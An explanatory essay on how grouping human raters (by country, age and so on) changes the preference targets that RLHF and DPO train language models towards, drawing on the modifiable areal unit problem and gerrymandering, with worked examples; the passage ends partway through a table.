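# How the grouping of human raters changes the preferences that language models are trained towards

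## From individual ratings to one training target

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then adjust its behaviour in a second phase, post-training, which relies partly on human judgement. People called raters or annotators read two responses to the same request and choose the better one, and the developers train the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. Raters often disagree, so developers have to combine their choices into one ranking or score of responses. Training moves the model towards this combined ranking or score, called the preference target.

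A developer who knows the raters' countries or ages can divide them into groups before combining their ratings. The division is called a partition if each rater belongs to exactly one group. The same ratings may yield different targets under different partitions, even with only nine raters.

Suppose a user asks how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. Response A recommends confronting the colleague, and response B recommends speaking privately to a manager. Nine raters, one for each combination of three countries and three age bands, choose as follows.

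| | Under 30 | 30 to 55 | Over 55 | Majority in country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | A | A | B | **A** |
| Country 2 | A | B | A | **A** |
| Country 3 | B | B | B | **B** |
| Majority in age band | **A** | **B** | **B** | |

Five of the nine raters prefer B. If the developer takes the majority choice within each group and gives every group one vote, A wins two to one when the raters are grouped by country, but B wins two to one when they are grouped by age. The raters and their preferences are the same in both cases.

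### One comparison, step by step

The standard method for training on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs. If several annotators judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgements, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

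The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual preference record as a triple: a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. The triple does not record who made the choice. The textbook also warns against treating the choice as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure, within a cultural context, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

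Combining ratings only loosely resembles an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voters in a textbook election all rank the same short list of candidates. In RLHF, each rater sees a tiny sample of the possible responses, no rater is guaranteed to judge any particular pair, and the aim is to score responses that nobody has rated yet.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the chance that a rater prefers A to the difference between two scores:

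$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability the same, because the formula uses only the gap.

Fitting a reward model runs the formula backwards. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

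$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

For the nine raters above, with $d$ as the gap between A and B, the sum is $-4\log\sigma(d)-5\log\sigma(-d)$. It is smallest where $\sigma(d)=4/9$, so $d=\ln(4/5)\approx-0.22$. The fitted model puts A slightly below B. (A real reward model is a neural network that fits a great many pairs at once, so it will rarely land exactly on the gap for any one of them.)

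The next step is to train the language model itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting distribution. The exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model gives only A and B, equally often. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives A and B in the ratio 4 to 5, just as the raters chose. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $(4/5)^{10}$, about 0.11, and the model gives B nine times in ten. Actual training only approximates this solution,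 but a one-vote margin can still turn into nearly uniform behaviour, so it matters a good deal whether the target is above or below one half.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. It replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the customer supplies a prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred response, and tuning makes the first more probable and the second less probable. DPO does not address disagreement among raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO has no theory of whose preferences count either.

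### Human preferences beside other training signals in 2026

Post-training no longer relies on RLHF alone. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded answers is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). For mathematics and code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. For open-ended work, developers write rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one before the results are combined into a single reward.

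The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the most detail on how these signals mix. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it first applies checked tasks and RLHF together, sending each sample to the matching verifier or reward model. It then trains specialist "teacher" models and has a single student model learn from all of them. NVIDIA trains the alignment teacher mainly by RLHF to match human preferences in chat. This teacher supervises 20% of the prompts in the first stage of the student's training, compared with 35% for the teacher for agentic tasks and 25% for the reasoning teacher. In the second stage, the alignment teacher's share rises to 30%. These percentages are shares of prompts in one phase of training and don't measure how much each teacher influences the finished model.

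The signals also mix inside the reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a single reward model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, votes from the public comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety data. Its training target therefore combines the choices of different annotator pools, meaning groups of raters reached through different channels, in this case visitors to a voting site and the raters behind a curated dataset. NVIDIA's recent reward models are generative, which means they reason in text about a pair of responses before scoring them. Developers train them to predict the right scores and ranking, whereas older reward models fit a Bradley–Terry score. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) judges a pair against written principles if the developer supplies any, and otherwise by general helpfulness and quality.

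The other large laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and adds that workers from data platforms help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage about these workers gives no numbers or countries. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data as one of three kinds of post-training data, along with instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, user interactions, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It has no separate entry for preference ratings, which could fall under several of those categories.

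The grouping of raters affects only part of a current model's training. It should make almost no difference to training that checks whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. It can matter more for tone, personal advice and contested subjects, where developers still rely on human judgment.

### Where group labels drop out, and where they can come back

An ordinary pooled fit ignores rater groups. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) takes each annotator's probability of choosing one response over the other, averages these probabilities with equal weight, and fits the reward to that average. The loss is a sum with one term per choice, so grouping the terms differently does not change the total. In the table, A gets four votes whether they are counted by country (2, 2 and 0) or by age (2, 1 and 1), so the fitted gap is $-0.22$ under either partition,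 and under any other. A reward model may still learn to score responses to Hindi prompts differently from responses to English ones, since the prompt is part of its input, but relabelling the raters does not affect this.

Pooling is still not neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the pooled score as a summary of an aggregation rule that the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function jointly determine. A rater who judges a thousand pairs contributes a hundred times as many terms to the sum as a rater who judges ten. But dividing raters into groups has no effect unless some step uses the groups, which can happen in four places.

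Raters can be grouped as early as recruitment, when a developer can set quotas by country or age band before anyone sees a prompt. In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) recommend following survey research by defining the target population, then recruiting to stratified quotas through several channels. Whether quotas make sense depends on what the raters are for. On Coyne's account, a developer who wants raters to extend the company's own judgement should pick people likely to reproduce it, and one who wants evidence about a difficult matter should pick people who know about it. A representative sample is essential when raters are meant to have some authority of their own to decide how the model behaves. Outsiders can seldom tell which purpose a laboratory had in mind. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators'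 backgrounds after 2022.

Weights are applied after the ratings are collected. Survey statisticians use post-stratification, which estimates results within cells of the population and weights each cell by its known share of that population. Suppose Country 3 has half the population of each of the other two. Its three raters then count for half a vote each, so B's total falls from 5 to 3.5 and A leads with 4. The fitted gap moves from $-0.22$ to $+0.13$, which reverses the target.

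A developer can also fit a separate reward model for each group, so that the language model can follow different targets for different users. Fitting by country gives a gap of $\ln 2$, about $+0.69$, in favour of A in Country 1, while fitting by age gives a gap of $-0.69$, in favour of B, in the middle band. The middle-aged rater in Country 1, who chose A, would get A from a model tuned to their country and B from a model tuned to their age. A small group can also be unanimous, as Country 3 is. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the fit has no finite solution unless the developer penalises large scores.

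Training separate models for different groups requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and the raters' choices alone may not reveal this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The alternative is to record group labels when collecting the ratings, as the PRISM dataset does. Many datasets keep too little information for this. Xu and colleagues note that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into one label.

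The last place where grouping matters is the objective, or any voting rule that takes groups as its units. The best-known example is the max-min objective, which makes the worst-served group as well off as possible. In the table, response A gets no votes in its weakest country, while response B gets one in three in its weakest, so max-min by country selects B. When raters are grouped by age, each response gets one vote in three in its weakest age band, so the two tie.

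Taking a majority vote also groups raters, and this is more common than the opening example may suggest. If three people judge each item and the dataset stores only the majority choice, each panel of three works as a group. The discarded votes often carry information. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

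### Composition effects and partition effects

Two different things can happen when a developer "changes the groups", and the literature on raters often runs them together.

A composition effect is a change in the target caused by changing which raters are counted or how much weight they have. If two more raters from Country 1 join the nine and both choose A, the pooled vote goes from 5–4 for B to 6–5 for A. Any change in the target from halving the weight of Country 3 is also a composition effect.

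A partition effect is a change in the training target that occurs because the developer groups the same ratings differently but combines them under the same rule. Switching from country to age in the opening table causes a partition effect. This is a zoning effect because the number of groups stays at three. Dividing the same nine people into more or fewer groups would cause a scale effect.

A change in raters' weights can be either a partition effect or a composition effect. Suppose raters are grouped by country and every group counts equally. If one country supplies a single rater and another supplies eight, the lone rater has eight times the weight of each of the others. Regrouping everyone by age could remove that advantage. This would be a partition effect, because the weights change only as a result of the regrouping, while the rule and the ratings stay fixed. If the developer sets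 new weights directly, the change is a composition effect.

When a developer replaces country quotas with age quotas, the new quotas bring in different people with different ratings, so any resulting change in the target includes a composition effect and can't be attributed to the partition alone. An experiment that trains one model on ratings from Americans and another on ratings from Indians has the same problem. It can show that the people differ, but to test whether the grouping matters, the experimenter would have to keep all the ratings, fix a rule that uses groups, and redraw only the groups.

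## How redrawing boundaries changes results in geography and elections

Geographers have run experiments of that kind since the 1930s, with census areas in place of raters, and the statistics they compute often change with the boundaries. This is called the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP). Wong (2004) explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that people draw the boundaries of counties, districts and census units more or less artificially and can always redraw them, and that each new set of boundaries produces a different dataset from the same population.

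### Two classic demonstrations

Gehlke and Biehl published the first demonstration of this effect in 1934, in a short paper on census data. They correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across census tracts, then repeatedly merged the tracts into fewer, larger areas and recalculated the correlation from the same data. (A correlation of −1 or +1 means that the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means no linear relation.) *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* (Reynolds, 1998) reports that the correlation grew stronger with every merger, from −0.502 for the original tracts to −0.763 for the largest areas. The square of the correlation is usually interpreted as the share of variation in delinquency that rents account for, and it rose from 25% to 58%.

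This is a scale effect, because the number of areas fell. Scale effects don't always go in one direction. Another series in the same paper began at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621.

Openshaw and Taylor gave the problem its name in 1979, in *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients*. They correlated the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote with the share of residents over 65 across Iowa's 99 counties. They then merged the counties into six groups in several ways a researcher might plausibly choose.

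| Division of Iowa | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.35 |
| Six congressional districts | 0.27 |
| Six districts proposed by Republicans | 0.48 |
| Six districts proposed by Democrats | 0.63 |
| Six functional regions | 0.71 |
| Six urban and rural types | 0.86 |

Five of the rows have the same number of groups, so the differences among them are zoning effects. The link between age and voting is weak across the congressional districts but very strong across the urban and rural types. Openshaw and Taylor also generated 10,000 random zonings at each scale. They estimated that at many scales, an analyst could get almost any correlation between −0.999 and +0.999 by choosing the zoning.

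Reynolds later repeated the exercise on the same map of Iowa, using artificial data with the same county-level correlation. The results below come from 1,000 random zonings at each scale.

| Number of zones | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −0.54 | 0.70 |
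| 10 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

The scale effect is the change from one row to the next, and the zoning effect is the gap between lowest and highest within a row. Here the average correlation drifts down as the zones get larger, whereas Gehlke and Biehl's went up. The drift is small beside the spread. With ten zones, the choice of map matters far more than the choice of scale. (Reynolds picked this series because it was among the most extreme at ten zones, so a typical one would spread less.)

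### What averaging removes

The mechanism is easiest to see in the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Suppose $N$ small areas form $M$ zones, with $n_i$ areas in zone $i$. Reynolds splits the covariance across all the areas into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i(\bar x_i-\bar x)(\bar y_i-\bar y)}_{\text{between zones}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(X,Y)}_{\text{within zones}}$$

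Here $\bar x_i$ is the average of $X$ in zone $i$, $\bar x$ is the overall average, and $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance among the areas inside zone $i$. The total on the left does not depend on the zones, but an analyst who has only zone averages can compute only the between-zone part. The size of the missing within-zone part depends on where the boundaries are drawn.

Four neighbourhoods in a square are enough to reverse a result.

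| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 |
| South | X = 2, Y = 3 | X = 3, Y = 2 |

Across the four, the covariance is 0.75 and the correlation is 0.6. Merging each row gives a northern zone that averages (0.5, 0.5) and a southern one that averages (2.5, 2.5). The between-zone covariance is 1.00, the within-zone covariance is −0.25, and the correlation of the averages is +1. Merging each column gives averages of (1, 2) in the west and (2, 1) in the east. The between-zone covariance is then −0.25, the within-zone covariance is 1.00, and the correlation of the averages is −1. In both cases the two covariances add up to 0.75. The correlations are exactly +1 and −1 because there are only two zones and two points always lie on a line, but the sign could also change with more zones.

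Variance splits in the same way, except that its within-zone part can't be negative. Merging areas therefore reduces the variance or leaves it unchanged, while the covariance can rise or fall. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so it rises when that product shrinks proportionally more than the covariance and falls when it shrinks less. This is why nobody has found a simple rule for whether merging raises or lowers the correlation.

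The effect of merging regions depends largely on whether neighbours resemble each other, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. Reynolds merged 400 artificial regions into 40 zones, again 1,000 times. Merging removed about 58% of the covariance when neighbouring regions were strongly alike, and about 96% when they tended to differ. The average correlation barely changed. Pairs of variables that started with a correlation of 0.80 finished at 0.75 on average in the first case and at 0.80 in the second. But the variation from one map to another grew, especially where neighbours differed, so the correlation from a single map may be far from the average.

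The same arithmetic applies to the nine raters in the opening example. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance among the nine is 20/81. The variance among the country averages (2/3, 2/3 and 0) is 8/81, or 40% of the total. The variance among the age averages (2/3, 1/3 and 1/3) is 2/81, or 10%. A developer who records only group averages therefore loses 60% of the disagreement when raters are grouped by country and 90% when they are grouped by age.

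Redrawing boundaries changes overall averages much less than it changes correlations, provided each zone is weighted in proportion to what it contains. In simulations by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), new boundaries had no substantive effect on means, though changes of scale had a strong effect on variances. Wong's figures for Washington, D.C. show the effect of leaving out the weights. The city's population was 69% non-white in the 2000 census, but the unweighted average of the proportions is 72% across either 433 block groups or 188 census tracts, and 56% across 27 zip code areas. Weighting each area by its population would recover the citywide figure. A developer who gives each rater group one vote is also taking an unweighted average.

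Wong classifies the difference between tracts and zip codes as a zoning effect, although the number of areas also falls from 188 to 27. Scale and zoning effects are often hard to separate in real data, because larger units necessarily have different borders. Only comparisons that keep the number of areas fixed, like those between different divisions of Iowa into six groups, isolate the zoning effect.

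In *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, the statisticians Holt, Steel and Tranmer attribute the whole problem to models that leave out area effects, meaning whatever makes the people in an area more alike than people picked at random. They argue that including these effects can explain why results change with the boundaries. But this requires some information about the individuals or areas behind the averages, and analysts often have only the averages.

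### How well findings survive a new map

*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) tested how much this matters for published research. Its opening example correlates population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote within each American state, using units ranging from small towns to congressional districts. The correlation is generally positive, but the coefficients range from nearly −1 across Idaho's congressional districts to nearly +1 across those of Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is less alarming than it looks because the state has only two congressional districts, which guaranteed a near-perfect correlation, as with the two zones above.

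Their simulation is more informative. They filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with three variables, each either 0, 1 or missing in any cell. They then averaged the cells in square blocks of 4, 16, 25 and 100, and moved the blocks east or south one cell at a time. In the version where every value was equally likely, the mean of the outcome variable stayed at about 0.51, while its standard deviation fell from 0.50 for single cells to 0.33, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.07 as the blocks grew. Averaging removed nearly all the variation because the data had no spatial pattern.

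Lee and colleagues then ran regressions on each map. With unequal probabilities, one explanatory variable had a significant negative association with the outcome across single cells and a significant positive one on most of the block maps. Part of this reversal could be a composition effect, because the two analyses use slightly different data. A regression on single cells can use only the cells where all three values are present, whereas a block average can include a cell that lacks one of them. Comparisons between block maps are less affected by this problem.

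For those comparisons, Lee and colleagues examined how often a statistically significant result on one map was also significant on another, and they report the counts in their online appendix.

| Simulated data | Explanatory variable | Disagreements after a change of scale | Disagreements after a shift of borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | First | 2 of 15 | 8 of 80 |
| Equal probabilities | Second | 4 of 15 | 8 of 80 |
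| Unequal probabilities | First | 7 of 15 | 4 of 80 |
| Unequal probabilities | Second | 4 of 15 | 28 of 80 |

Most pairs of maps agreed. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the failures were unpredictable, and the last column supports this. The same procedure generated both variables, yet one failed in 5% of the border checks and the other in 35%. (They give the lowest failure rate as more than 10%, but their own count is 4 in 80.) No pair of maps produced significant results with opposite signs. Where maps disagreed, a coefficient had only crossed the threshold of significance, which can happen after quite a small change.

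The 80 border checks are really 40, because the list includes each pair of maps in both orders. This doesn't change the percentages, but it makes them less certain. However, the checks moved the borders only slightly. Shifting a block of 100 cells by one column leaves 90 of its cells in place, and a researcher who switched from counties to school districts would change far more than that.

The reanalyses of real studies also gave mixed results. Colantone and Stanig found in 2018 that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily for Brexit. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with 39 larger regions instead of 167 small ones, the main finding held, although its significance was weaker in some models. With further regional controls, it lost significance in two of six models. The result for recent immigration changed more. Recent immigration had no significant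 relation to the Leave vote across the small regions, but across the larger ones, areas with more new arrivals were significantly less likely to vote Leave in several models.

When Lee and colleagues used the regional figures to predict individual voters' intentions, the import effect was significant with the smallest regions, not significant with the middle tier, and significant again with the 11 largest. So the usual explanation, that fewer units mean less precision, can't explain all of the changes. Some of them may have little to do with boundaries, because the region-level models also dropped the original study's controls for broad region, which could change the coefficients on its own.

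They also revisited Anoll's 2018 study of how neighbours reward political participation, replacing five-digit zip codes with larger three-digit areas. Many results stayed much the same. An exception was the effect of living among more Black neighbours on the social rewards that Black respondents attached to attending a rally. The estimate hardly changed, from 0.058 to 0.052, but its standard error rose from 0.025 to 0.039, so it was no longer significant. The larger areas gave weaker evidence for the same finding.

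Other results held when the spatial scale changed. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin that found no discernible effect of school shootings on elections at any of several scales. Fourteen articles in the two leading journals that Lee and colleagues reviewed had run some check of this kind.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a good reason for choosing the original map is worth more than a check against one alternative. If a theory concerns who controls the town hall, the municipality is the right unit and results for other units are irrelevant. Smaller units are not automatically better, since they can create variation unrelated to the cause under study. Where several units remain plausible, Wong suggests reporting the range of results across all of them, an idea that election researchers have taken furthest.

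### Packing, cracking and the limits of a map

A district election discards even more information than an average does, because winning a district by one vote counts the same as winning it by thousands. Whoever draws the boundaries can exploit this in two ways. Cracking spreads a party's supporters thinly, so that the party loses many districts. Packing crowds them into a few districts, which the party wins with far more votes than it needs.

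Take 25 voters, of whom 10 support the Blue party, and divide them into five districts of five.

| Blue voters in each district | Blue seats | |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Cracked |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Packed and cracked |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Packed |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | Drawn in Blue's favour |

With 40% of the vote, Blue can win anything from no seats to a majority, depending on where the boundaries are drawn. It can win at most three seats, because each seat takes three voters and Blue has only ten.

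In Pennsylvania, a 2018 state court case led to a new congressional map, and the state's delegation went from 13 Republicans and 5 Democrats to 9 of each. The mathematician Duchin asks whether this followed from a shift in the vote or just from the new lines. In the terms used for raters, the first would be a composition effect and the second a partition effect, and the seat change mixes the two. Separating them would require counting the votes from a single election under both maps.

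Comparing seats with votes can be a misleading way to judge a district map, as Massachusetts shows. *Locating the Representational Baseline* (Duchin et al., 2019) studies the state, which has nine seats in the House of Representatives. Republicans there often receive 30% to 40% of the two-party vote in statewide elections, and a bare majority in one district takes only about 6% of the statewide vote. Proportionally, Republicans might expect about three seats, but at the time of the study they had won none since 1994.

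The researchers found that the cause was how evenly Republican voters were spread across the state, not gerrymandering. Using small-area results from past statewide elections, they checked whether any set of areas with the population of a district would have had a Republican majority. For several of the elections, none would have, even if the set combined the most Republican areas from all over the state, whether or not they touched. In those elections, every legal plan would have given all nine seats to the Democrats, even though Republican voters were numerous.

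The table of 25 voters shows why this is possible. Blue can win three seats only if somebody can assign voters to districts one at a time. If the voters instead live in five buildings, each with two Blue voters and three others, and no boundary may cut through a building, every district is 40% Blue, whatever the map. In the covariance equation, all the variation is then within buildings, and no arrangement of whole buildings can turn it into variation between districts.

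Too much concentration can hurt a party as well. In 2010, Florida voters approved constitutional amendments requiring compact and contiguous districts, after a coalition of interest groups campaigned against what it saw as deliberate pro-Republican gerrymandering. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013), Chen and Rodden argued that much of this kind of bias arises without deliberate intent. Democrats cluster in cities, so even districts drawn without regard to party tend to pack them together. Fowler argues in *Race, space, and the geography of representation* that racial minorities' chances of fair representation similarly depend on how clustered or dispersed they are and on what caused that pattern.

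### Ensembles as a baseline

If proportional seats are the wrong standard for judging a plan, analysts now compare it with an ensemble, a large collection of alternative plans that a computer draws at random under the legal rules. A common method starts with a valid plan, merges two neighbouring districts, and splits the merged area along a new line that keeps the populations nearly equal and each district in one piece. The computer repeats these steps many thousands of times. The analyst then adds up the votes from one election under every plan and records how many seats each party would win.

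The result is a distribution of seats specific to the state, its voters and the rules. If most plans give a party seven or eight seats and the disputed plan gives it eleven, geography is unlikely to explain the difference. The disputed plan is ordinary if nearly every plan gives the party eleven, even if that split looks lopsided. For the Massachusetts elections where no Republican district was possible, every plan in an ensemble would give Democrats nine seats, so the actual nine would not be evidence of manipulation.

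No computer can list every plan for a real state, but a tiny case is easy to count in full. Suppose four of nine voters prefer A and five prefer B. There are 280 ways to divide them into three districts of three. A carries two districts in 60 of these, or 21%. A map that gives A the victory is therefore somewhat unusual, though hardly proof of anything. (The grouping by country in the opening example is one of these 60.)

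An ensemble can show that a plan is an outlier among the plans that satisfy certain rules, but it does not settle what is fair, because somebody has to choose the rules. If analysts leave out a legal requirement, such as the protection of minority representation, they are comparing the plan with maps that no state could adopt. The sampling method can also favour some kinds of plan, such as those with compact districts. So analysts usually try several settings, and the result is much more convincing if the plan is an outlier under all of them.

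### From districts to groups of raters

The covariance equation applies to raters grouped by age just as it does to counties grouped into districts, because none of its terms refers to location. For raters, the counterpart of spatial autocorrelation is how much more those with the same group label agree than raters picked at random. If they agree no more than that, group averages differ only by chance, but small groups can still look distinctive even though their labels are unrelated to preferences. With raters evenly divided between two responses, the averages of groups of three would have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 for groups of a hundred.

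The exposure also depends on the rule, as it does in geography. A pooled reward model resembles a population-weighted mean, which stays put when the boundaries move. A rule that gives each group one vote resembles a district election. (Theorists have worked out which voting rules are immune to redistricting, and the list is short.)

The analogy is weaker in other respects, because districts must usually be contiguous and rater groups need not be. Every contiguous plan is also a possible grouping without contiguity, so removing the requirement can only widen the range of possible results. The Massachusetts result carries over in part, since the researchers ignored contiguity when they looked for a Republican district. But they kept their small areas whole, while a developer who can assign raters one at a time can always give a sizeable minority a majority in some group. This becomes impossible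 only if the developer must work with ready-made blocks, such as everyone in a given country and age band, and opinion is split in much the same way in every block.

People also live in one district at a time, whereas a rater belongs to a country, an age band, a language community and other groups at the same time. Dividing raters into separate groups means either using one of these characteristics and ignoring the rest, or combining several and getting very small groups. Alternatively, the groups could overlap, with one vote each. In the opening example, there would then be six votes, one for each of the three countries and three age bands, and A and B would tie at three each. This avoids choosing between country and age, but someone still has to choose which groups to include. Adding a third characteristic would break the tie one way or the other, and raters who belong to more of the included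 groups would gain influence.

Mapmakers can use past votes, but they must fix the districts before the election. A developer can wait until the ratings are in, try several groupings and keep the one that gives the preferred target. With the nine raters, the developer could group by country to get A or by age to get B. Someone who saw only the finished target couldn't tell that the grouping had been chosen this way.

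## How grouping enters the arithmetic of a reward model

The choice of groups can also change the scores that a reward model learns. Suppose fifteen raters compare two answers to a medical question, a direct one (D) and one hedged with warnings (H). Five raters come from each of three countries, and five belong to each of three age groups. The table shows how many raters in each cell prefer D.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Total |
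|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | **3 of 5** |
| Country B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | **3 of 5** |
| Country C | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | **1 of 5** |
| Total | **5 of 5** | **1 of 5** | **1 of 5** | **7 of 15** |

H leads D by 8 votes to 7. If each group has one vote instead, D wins two of the three countries but only one of the three age groups. The results differ because five of D's seven supporters are in the young group, where three would have been enough to win, whereas grouping by country lets six of the seven help to win a country.

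The effect on the reward model depends on which labels the developer keeps. If the developer keeps all fifteen choices, the fitted gap between D and H is $\ln(7/8)\approx-0.13$ under any grouping. If the developer keeps only one majority label per group, the gap is $\ln 2\approx+0.69$ by country and $-0.69$ by age. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model would then give D almost always in the first case and almost never in the second. (A max-min objective would also reverse between the two groupings, but in the other direction, choosing H by country and D by age.)

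Fifteen people can be divided into three groups of five in 126,126 ways. D wins two groups in 35,280 of these divisions, or 28%, so the result from grouping by country is not rare.

### How small a winning minority can be

D has 47% of the raters here, but it could win with fewer. With $k$ groups of $m$ raters, both odd numbers, a response needs $(m+1)/2$ supporters in each of $(k+1)/2$ groups. As a share of all raters, that is

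$$\frac{(k+1)(m+1)}{4km}$$

With three groups of five, 6 of the 15 raters, or 40%, are enough to form a majority in most groups. With nine groups of nine, the smallest sufficient share is 25 in 81, or 31%, and with 101 groups of 101 it is 25.5%. The share approaches a quarter but always stays above it. *Political Districting without Geography* (Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker, 2021) proved the equivalent result for elections. If districts have equal populations and mapmakers can ignore geography, a party with more than a quarter of the voters can control the legislature.

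Their example of 26% holds only if there are enough districts. By their formula, a party with 26% can win at most five seats out of ten, and the smallest legislature it could control has 27 seats. With only three groups, a minority always needs more than a third of the raters, however large the groups are. A developer who groups raters into a handful of countries is therefore less exposed to minority control than one who uses dozens of small demographic cells.

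### Averaging scores instead of votes

One vote per group is a crude rule, and a developer might prefer to fit a separate reward model for each group and average the scores, weighting each group by its size. Moving the group boundaries can still change this average, although it wouldn't change a size-weighted average of shares.

| | Share of raters | Prefer D to H | Score gap, D minus H |
|---|---|---|---|
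| Group one | 35% | 99% | +4.60 |
| Group two | 65% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Weighted average of the two gaps | | | **+0.71** |
| Pooled fit | 100% | 47.65% | **−0.09** |

The pooled fit puts H slightly ahead, but the averaged scores put D well ahead, with a predicted 67% chance of winning a comparison. Both calculations use the same ratings and weight the groups by size.

They differ because the logistic function, which converts a score gap into a probability, is curved. It flattens out near 0 and 1, so large changes in the gap make little difference to the probability there. In the other direction, a share $p$ converts to a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so small changes in a share near 0 or 1 change the gap a lot. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the gap, while a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Even if everyone in group one preferred D, its pooled share would be only 48%, and D would still lose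 the pooled vote. But group one's score gap has no upper limit, and the weighted average favours D once about 93% of the group prefer it.

Now suppose the developer divides the same raters by something unrelated to their preferences, such as whether their birthday falls on an odd or even date. About 47.65% of each group would prefer D, so both gaps and their average would be −0.09. The developer still fits by group and averages by size, but the target changes from D to H. This is a partition effect, and it occurs even though no group has more than its proportional weight.

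Which answer is better depends on why 99% of group one's ratings favour D. If each member strongly prefers D and picks H by mistake one time in a hundred, the gap of 4.60 measures something like strength of feeling, and the average gives a minority extra weight for caring more. If 99 people mildly prefer D and one prefers H, the gap measures only how much they agree. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same number in both cases. A single rating can also change the result. With 100 ratings from group one, the averaged scores favour D if 93 choose it and H if 92 do.

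### When every group disagrees with the pooled fit

Pooling can produce a stranger reversal if the groups judge different responses. Suppose raters never compare X with Y, but compare each with a third response, Z.

| | X beats Z | Y beats Z |
|---|---|---|
| Group one | 85 of 100 (85%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Group two | 1 of 10 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Pooled | 86 of 110 (78%) | 29 of 110 (26%) |

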